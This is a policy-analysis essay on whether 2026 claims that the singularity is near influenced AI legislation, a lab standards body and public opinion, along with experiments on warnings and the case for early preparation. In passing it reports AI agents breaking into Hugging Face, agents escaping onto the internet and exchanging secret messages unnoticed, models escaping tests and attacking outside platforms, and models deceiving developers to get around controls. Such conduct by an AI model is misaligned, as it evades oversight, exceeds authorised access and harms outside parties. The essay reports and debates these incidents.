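On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the standards body with Anthropic and Google, and said the idea came from Hassabis (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and asked who gets to write them.

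Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with their safety group without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them.

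This makes the critics' case stronger than it was in July. FINRA answers to the SEC, and Hassabis's original body would also have had a federal overseer. A body that belongs to three companies cannot make its tests mandatory for a fourth, so Bengio's path from voluntary to mandatory testing now requires a new law or order.

### The break-in and Congress

Congress moved faster after the break-in at Hugging Face than after any speech. On July 23, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a direct response. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, also because of the break-in, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*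 (Kelley, 2026). On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, the same day as the kill switch bill and nine days after Hassabis's essay. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described an earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan on June 4, so the timing doesn't show that the act was a response to either.

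The July version concentrates on the largest developers, who would have to publish information on their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the auditors and have 180 days to write the main rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's stated reason is that AI is "advancing rapidly" and that regulation has to keep pace, but he makes no claim there about how soon AI will reach any particular level.

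### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to:

- ban superintelligent AI permanently;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place;
- create a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
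- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- seek international agreements to the same effect.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, argues for the ban by citing incidents rather than quoting anyone who says that superintelligence is near. It says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and it criticizes OpenAI for taking almost two weeks to notice. It also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became unsafe, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honor them.

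Senator Bernie Sanders does quote AI executives when they support his case. His office's earlier announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Hassabis, Amodei and Musk on being willing to slow down or pause. A politician who distrusts these companies has more use for admissions that support his bill than for forecasts that could be taken as advertising.

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. Its definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes AGI and perhaps some existing models, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The ban could therefore take effect soon even if superintelligence is not near.

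The bill has not become law. When Senator Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get, and suggested that its main significance might be that he saw an audience for much tougher rules. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September. A new bill is therefore weak evidence that Congress as a whole has been moved to act.

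### Self-improvement in the November proposals

On November 18 California published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned in September. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

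The announcement gives two reasons: "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside platforms, and growing concern about AI companies' push to use AI to build new AI. That concern stems partly from the companies' own statements, since outsiders know about the push largely through them. OpenAI, for example, has published a target date for an automated researcher. But these statements describe what the companies are trying to do, and the announcement does not mention the singularity or quote any executive on how near it is.

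California defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read strictly, that would exempt a company whose staff approve one step in each cycle, and the first dangerous version would probably work that way. The proposals currently have no legal force. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

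A day after California acted, Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the bill now has a separate category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and sets a federal floor for AI rules. The floor is a shift from the project's June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years. On the same day, three House members previewed another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

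By then Washington had measurements, which were imperfect but better evidence than speeches. Hashim and colleagues trace November's sharp rise in alarm to METR's assessment of Anthropic, and say newer data from OpenAI added to it. METR's numbers can hardly explain the California report, though, because Newsom had ordered it two months earlier.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying their employers were close to fully automating AI research and asking the US government to build the ability to "pace" it through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims one by one and drew up more than twenty recommendations, including joint US–Chinese guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. By November "pacing" had become a common word in the debate. Hashim and colleagues thought a state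 law to pace AI, for example by limiting the share of computing power that goes to research, could pass early in 2027.

### Finance ministries and Beijing

Hassabis and Clark both wanted economists to take notice. The clearest sign of interest from a finance ministry is Bessent's work on the FINRA-style plan, which came before Clark's IMF lecture in October. That plan concerned testing models for safety and did not address tax revenue, unemployment or who would own the gains.

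Part of the reason may be that nobody asked finance ministries for anything so specific. In his essay, Hassabis says how often a regulator should update its tests. On the economy, he only asks, near the end, what new economic models a world without scarcity would need, and says technologists should not answer that question alone. Clark's lecture has had no visible effect on policy yet, though seven weeks is a short time for a finance ministry to act.

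In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

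American executives had spent much of the year saying that something like an intelligence explosion was under way. The essay also followed months of news about American models breaking into other companies' systems. China had its own reason to stress the danger, because it was already promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the case for governing AI globally is stronger the more frightening AI looks. The essay shows what a leading party journal is now willing to print, but it does not bind any Chinese laboratory.

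### How much can talk take credit for?

Claims that the singularity is near could precede government measures without causing them, because more capable models lead to both. The progress in agents and coding that prompted Hassabis to speak also let agents break into Hugging Face, and it alarmed officials directly. We would therefore expect many such claims shortly before governments acted, even if the claims had no influence.

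The order of events can also hide influence. The kill switch bill came days after the break-in, but somebody must have already believed that a government might need to switch off an AI. Years of warnings about machines escaping control may have created that belief, and the break-in may have prompted lawmakers to act on it. Lawmakers also choose which reasons to give. Private briefings leave little trace in a bill, and a senator who campaigns against "Big Tech oligarchs" is unlikely to credit one of them with the idea.

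The details of a proposal are better evidence of influence than its timing. Many people could have decided in July that AI needed oversight, but few would have thought of modelling it on a regulator for stockbrokers. When the White House considered a FINRA-style plan and three rival companies began to build one, Hassabis's influence was plain, and OpenAI acknowledged it. Self-improvement is another such detail. It went from OpenAI's blueprint and a senator's letter in June to California's proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act in November, though by then lawmakers also had METR's measurements as a separate reason to worry about it.

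On this evidence, talk of the singularity has mainly influenced what proposals contain, while the timing of government action has depended on models and incidents. The talk that had influence included recommendations for action. The "foothills" remark had no identifiable effect on any of these measures, although it may have brought the July essay more readers.

The appeal with the most support also failed to move the government. On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and within two weeks the companies were planning to go on without the government. The only measure clearly due to Hassabis is the labs' standards body, and so far no government takes part in it.

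## How do people respond to warnings that a great change is near?

In 2026, warnings and incidents came so close together that it is hard to tell which influenced governments. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who receives a warning. Several teams have run such experiments on AI, though most measured participants' opinions within minutes of their reading a text. Hassabis wanted people to prepare, which requires more than a change of opinion.

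### Warnings of catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

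The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

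This is good evidence that the warnings do not distract individual readers, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can rate both dangers highly, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

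A longer warning can have a larger effect, at least on people who came to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no comparison group, Soares was both speaker and co-author, and the audience was unusual even before the talk. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, their median answer was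 5 percent.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a set of alarming articles they called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterward, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. Because the study compared answers from before and after the reading, some of the change could have come from answering similar questions twice.

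### Does a nearer date alarm people more?

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang that is the closest thing to a test of how people respond to claims that a great change is near. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of professions, each with a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group was given no date.

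The 2026 group was not the most worried, which is evidence against the idea that nearness alarms people. The earlier dates did not increase concern about losing jobs, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading a forecast, whatever its date, raised concern about unemployment from technology but did not change which policies people wanted. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible.

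Given that explanation, the result may not hold today. In March 2024, the idea that AI could replace teachers and software engineers within two years sounded far-fetched. People who have followed AI's progress since then may find an early date easier to believe, and so more worrying. The study was also about jobs, and nobody has run the same test with warnings about loss of control or an intelligence explosion.

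*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) varied the tone of the message instead of the date. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

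| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed opinions, but getting people to act was harder. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition about AI, but only around 3 percent followed the link and signed one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue lowers mobilization overall. They suggest this may be one reason parties have avoided the subject.

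In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Claims about the singularity are very different from the messages they recommend.

### Legislators and security officials

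Whether warnings reach legislators matters more than whether they reach ordinary readers, because legislators can regulate AI. In a field experiment described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control only described the organization that sent it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

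*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about competition between the United States and China. A story about the singularity might get attention in the same way. But the experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and "engagement" meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes much less commitment than voting for a bill.

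Some officials expect great change soon. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 87 percent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Sixty-three percent expected systems resembling AGI by 2032. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level they considered acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level.

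These officials had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide the safeguards they wanted. Telling them again that AGI is near would probably add little, because they lack testing capacity and a quick way to respond. They may not be typical, since more than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A budget official who has never thought about AGI might answer differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

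### Polls on pace and danger

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. Earlier that year the Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 US citizens and found that 41 percent of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing work to AI. Among those with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats were worried, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

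The size of a majority depends on how the question is asked. In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent, depending on how pollsters described it. The off-switch figure came from asking people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to increase agreement.

Expectations about the pace of AI vary even more. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 percent of the adults it surveyed expected expert-level AI within two years. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the public's median answer was 2037. It makes little sense to expect expert-level AI by 2028 but not expect AI to do an expert's day of programming reliably until 2037. The two surveys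 questioned different people, but many of them probably had no settled view until they were asked, like the researchers who gave dates 69 years apart for much the same event.

A poll also cannot show what caused an opinion. A worried voter may have heard Altman say we are in the singularity, read about the Hugging Face break-in, or watched a colleague lose a job. To separate these causes, pollsters would need to follow the same people over time or compare people who heard the claim with similar people who did not.

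### Underestimating exponential growth

People may believe every number in a forecast and still underestimate the change it predicts. Suppose a quantity doubles every month and has gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 a month will predict 44 after another nine months, when the correct answer is 4,096.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported that when people extended exponential series by intuition, often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

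Research during the COVID-19 pandemic was more encouraging. In three American studies from late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that people thought the virus was spreading more steadily than it was. Teaching them to avoid this bias raised both their estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele then tested different descriptions of the same epidemic. Most people badly underestimated how many infections a safety measure would prevent, but they did better when told how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate. When people were asked how much time the measure would gain, their median answer was correct.

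The Forecasting Research Institute's figures may show the bias in public forecasts about AI. The public expected the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours by the end of the year. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median date for eight hours was ten years later. The survey did not test for the bias, and some people may have expected progress to slow. The experts' median date, 2030, was also later than steady doubling would give.

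To correct the bias, people need a number they can follow. During the pandemic, health authorities published new case counts every day, so anyone who had learned that cases were doubling every three days could check this within a week. METR's doubling times could serve a similar purpose for AI, though only for software tasks. People can't extrapolate from a word like "foothills". The correction also works only while the trend lasts. In 1970, a reader who had learned not to underestimate steep curves would have trusted von Foerster's population formula just before it failed.

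### Fear and a way to act

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. Much of the research is on health warnings, such as those about smoking. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the threat, and when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a test. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

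Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a harsher conclusion two years earlier. They looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behavior only if people believed they could do something that would work.

The two analyses disagree most about frightening messages that offer no remedy, which is the kind the public gets from a claim that the singularity is near. Such a claim should still have a modest effect if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right, but if Peters and colleagues are right, it may change what people think about AI without changing what they do. It is also unclear whether the singularity counts as a threat, since Altman presents it partly as the start of an age of abundance, and someone who believes him about that has no reason to take precautions.

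Officials can do more than the public. A legislator who heard about the foothills in May could have written a bill, and by July Hassabis had published a plan that the bill could include. A warning with a plan attached would probably work better on officials too, but this is an extrapolation, because the health experiments mostly tested whether people would protect themselves, while a minister who regulates AI is deciding for everyone else.

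### False alarms

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people ignore warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

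In a more recent study, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. Most people did not know the share and thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Research on hurricanes is also somewhat reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes threatened it in the summer of 1996. They found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on decisions about the second.

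Each method has a weakness. People may say in a survey that they would take shelter, then stay in bed when a siren sounds at night. Death counts measure actual outcomes, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

A tornado warning names an area and usually expires within an hour, so everyone can see whether the tornado came. Musk's forecast that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025 could be checked in the same way, and it was wrong. A claim about the singularity that gives no date cannot become a false alarm. People might still tire of hearing it year after year while their lives stay much the same, but the weather studies did not test that. The warnings in those studies also came from a public agency, the National Weather Service, which has no commercial interest in them, whereas most of the people who announce the singularity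 sell AI.

### The word itself

None of these experiments compared "singularity" with another name for the same forecast. The closest evidence is the main experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which 718 people read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the texts used humanlike language, such as saying that a model "thinks", and half described the same things in neutral terms. The wording had little or no effect on people's views, while the alarming articles, which had different content, changed some of those views. By analogy, a forecast of AGI by 2030 might have the same effect whether or not the speaker calls it the singularity.

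The analogy could easily fail. Most people have used a chatbot and can correct for an odd description of one, but a listener who has never heard of the singularity has to guess what it means. One might think of a film about killer robots, and another of a preacher announcing the end of the world. Morris (2026), in *VET*, counts Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* as hype and argues that such writing may lead people to trust AI too much, or to change how they save and what they study. These are reasonable guesses, but Morris offers no data for them.

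Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give people the same forecast with the word "singularity", with "AGI" or with neither, and vary whether it includes a date or a request for action and whether the speaker runs an AI company. A month later, they could check whether anyone had acted on it. No study appears to have tried this with the public or with the economists whose attention Hassabis hoped to get.

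## What is the case for saying now that the threshold is near?

One reason to warn people now is that preparation takes years. Suppose AI too powerful for existing institutions arrives in 2030. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, and a new agency needs two more to hire staff and write rules, the work has to start in 2026. If the government waits for proof until 2029, the rules won't be ready until 2033. This argument assumes that warning people about a singularity makes them prepare for one, which nobody has shown.

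In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement applying this reasoning to the economy. The economist Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. "Waiting for certainty means arriving too late," he said. Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

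Governments can sometimes move much faster than this, as the Commerce Department did in June when it froze Anthropic's models. An emergency order can stop a model overnight, but governments still need time to train examiners and negotiate a treaty.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest version of the lead-time argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions speed up much less. To illustrate this, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have had about as little time to respond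 as if technology had advanced at its usual pace but they had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only preparation that matters is alignment, which means making sure that AI systems have the goals their makers intend. They reason that an aligned AI could solve the remaining problems, while a misaligned one would take over and make all other plans useless.

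MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search far better. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late, so they see little to gain from preparing for either now, beyond having a few experts who understand them. They give four main reasons why other problems can't wait:

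- **Some dangers come first.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. Any superintelligence built later would then belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.
- **Early rules tend to last.** Countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and they may make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
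- **Some work is slow whoever helps.** Negotiating treaties, educating officials and replacing leaders can take years, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that much.
- **Some bargains require not knowing who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of it. They could agree to share while the outcome is uncertain, but afterward the winner would have no reason to sign.

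The fourth reason is the hardest to answer, because once the two countries know which of them is likely to win, no later advance in AI can make them uncertain again. It may also require the earliest action, since a country that becomes confident of winning will lose interest in sharing long before it has a superintelligence. The third reason is weaker, because AI could draft and translate a treaty in an afternoon, and governments that are frightened enough can ratify one quickly.

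This argument holds even if there is only a fair chance that the threshold is near. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50 percent, and think it quite possible that one will start by about 2035. The economists' statement is equally cautious, saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", in the text printed by Fortune (2026). The argument doesn't require the claim that the singularity has already begun, and if an explosion were well under way, some of these opportunities would already be gone. Clark avoided this difficulty at the IMF by adding that people still control AI and have a few years left to build safeguards, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026).

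### When does early action pay?

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparing for an intelligence explosion to home insurance, which you have to buy before a fire starts. A government that fails to prepare may lose far more than the money it would waste by preparing for an explosion that never comes.

How far this argument goes depends on the numbers. Suppose preparation costs a country $10 billion, and a runaway in AI would cost it $1 trillion if it were unprepared. Suppose also that preparation would prevent half of that loss and would have no value if the runaway never came. Early action then pays if

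p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of a runaway, e is the share of the loss that preparation prevents, L is the loss and C is the cost of preparing. Here e × L is $500 billion, so early action pays if p is above 2 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the country spends $10 billion to save $50 billion on average. An official who is 90 percent sure that the alarm is false should still prepare.

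Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Changed assumption | Early action pays above | At a probability of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | Prepare now |
| Preparation costs $100 billion | 20 percent | Don't |
| The loss is $100 billion | 20 percent | Don't |
| Preparation prevents 5 percent of the loss | 20 percent | Don't |
| Preparing after proof arrives still prevents 45 percent of the loss | 17 percent | Wait |

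In the last row, a government that waits spends the $10 billion only if the danger proves real. At a probability of 10 percent, acting now costs $60 billion on average, including the losses that preparation fails to prevent, and waiting costs $56 billion. The insurance argument therefore depends on the lead-time argument, because waiting is better if late preparation works almost as well as early preparation.

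Waiting is also more attractive if it will settle the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, give the example of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think more research could similarly show whether the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI is zero. A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the uncertainty is more like that about nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to remove. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the answer has to come while there is still time to use it, as it did for the asteroid, which was seven years away.

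They have a stronger objection to drastic measures, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Clark's own figures suggest how much such measures could cost. He told the IMF audience that, under certain conditions, Anthropic's internal model projects that the US economy will grow to $44 trillion by 2030, from a little over $30 trillion now. If a pause in AI development delayed a tenth of that gain by one year, it would cost about $1.4 trillion. That is more than the entire loss in the example, so the pause would cost more than it saved even if the runaway were certain. To justify a pause on these figures, its supporters have to assume a much larger loss, and many do, up to human extinction.

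### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

If the loss in the example is a quadrillion dollars instead of a trillion, preparation is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 50,000. Hardly anyone can tell a probability of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 50 million. The same formula would justify alarm about an invasion from space, or any other disaster someone can describe vividly. It would also support the opposite policy, because an opponent can imagine an equally large loss from delay, such as a plague that a more advanced AI would have cured.

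The best reply leaves out the tiny probabilities and vast losses. The example needed only a 2 percent chance and a loss of about 3 percent of one year's US output. Informed people put the chance of very powerful AI far above 2 percent. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for instance, imply a chance of about 40 percent that AGI will exist by 2050. AGI need not cause a disaster, but if it did so in one case in ten, the chance of disaster would still be 4 percent.

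This answers the objection for cheap preparation, but it does not help anyone who defends an expensive measure mainly by the size of the loss. Both sides also tend to overlook that nobody has measured e. A new testing office is a bargain if it would prevent half of the loss, but it wastes money, even in the example, if it would prevent a thousandth.

### Does it take a striking word?

A warning has to reach people to do any good. Hassabis complained to Axios in May that the conversation about AI reshaping society was largely confined to tech circles, and he chose a provocative term partly to change that. Clark wrote that he used the "privileged position" of giving the IMF lecture to tell economists, bankers and policymakers to expect rapid change. He acknowledged that they already tracked AI as one of many destabilizing forces, but argued that they were expecting too little. Someone who already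 has AI on a list of risks can add another technical forecast to that entry more easily than an announcement that the singularity has begun.

Central bankers had heard the technical version. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek described recursive self-improvement as a possible tipping point beyond which progress could accelerate, and mentioned the singularity only in a list of related concepts. A handout by the economist Markus Brunnermeier for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City covers AI trading programs that might manipulate market prices. He asks whether this calls for circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Central bankers know how to handle that problem, but Clark wanted them to think about a much larger one.

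The best support for this argument comes from the history of the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would get 49 in 1999 but −50 in 2000. Loeb (2026) recounts in *New Initials, Old Issues* that the programmer Robert Bemer published sober warnings about this in 1971 and 1979, to little effect. In 1993 the magazine Computerworld published an article about the bug by the consultant Peter de Jager and titled it "Doomsday 2000". De Jager recalls in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that this was the article that got everyone's attention.

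The title "Doomsday 2000" probably helped, and it contained a date, which "the singularity" does not. But the deadline was also much closer, seven years away instead of the 29 it had been for Bemer.

The economists' statement is evidence that the word "singularity" isn't needed. The statement came less than two months after Hassabis complained about his economist friends, and its announcement did not mention a singularity. His remark may have made some economists readier to sign, but the organizers used ordinary words to reach the profession he was worried about.

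### Would a named danger work better?

Officials know what a cyberattack is and whose job it is to stop one. The US government's quickest responses in 2026 came after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos models and the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which involved hacking. Hassabis called Mythos "a good warning shot across the bow".

The drawback is that a government alarmed by one danger tends to prepare only for that danger. An office that tests whether models can hack has no reason to work on a space treaty, or on how to stop a small group from seizing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the challenges of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. The claim that a threshold is near gives officials a reason to expect several unfamiliar problems at once, including some that nobody has yet demonstrated, and waiting for each to be demonstrated would leave less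 time to prepare.

Officials who want to plan across departments therefore need the broader claim, but the objection is still useful advice on how to get them to act. A speaker can also make the broader claim and follow that advice. In July, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. His warning names the dangers, and anyone can check it in January 2028.

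### What if the warning works?

If a government prepares and the disaster does not happen, the people who gave the warning may look foolish. Y2K is the standard example. Scientific American reported that the United States spent more than $100 billion looking for faults in critical computer systems, and that the world as a whole spent more than $250 billion. When January 1, 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that the media had fooled them, while the officials in charge said they had averted the problem.

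In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin looks back on the argument after 25 years. He was a skeptic at the time and recommended that most organizations repair faults as they appeared. His best evidence is that schools, small businesses and entire countries that did little or nothing to prepare also had few serious failures. Governments had even warned travelers to avoid Italy and Russia. If the preparations had prevented disaster, the unprepared should have fared much worse.

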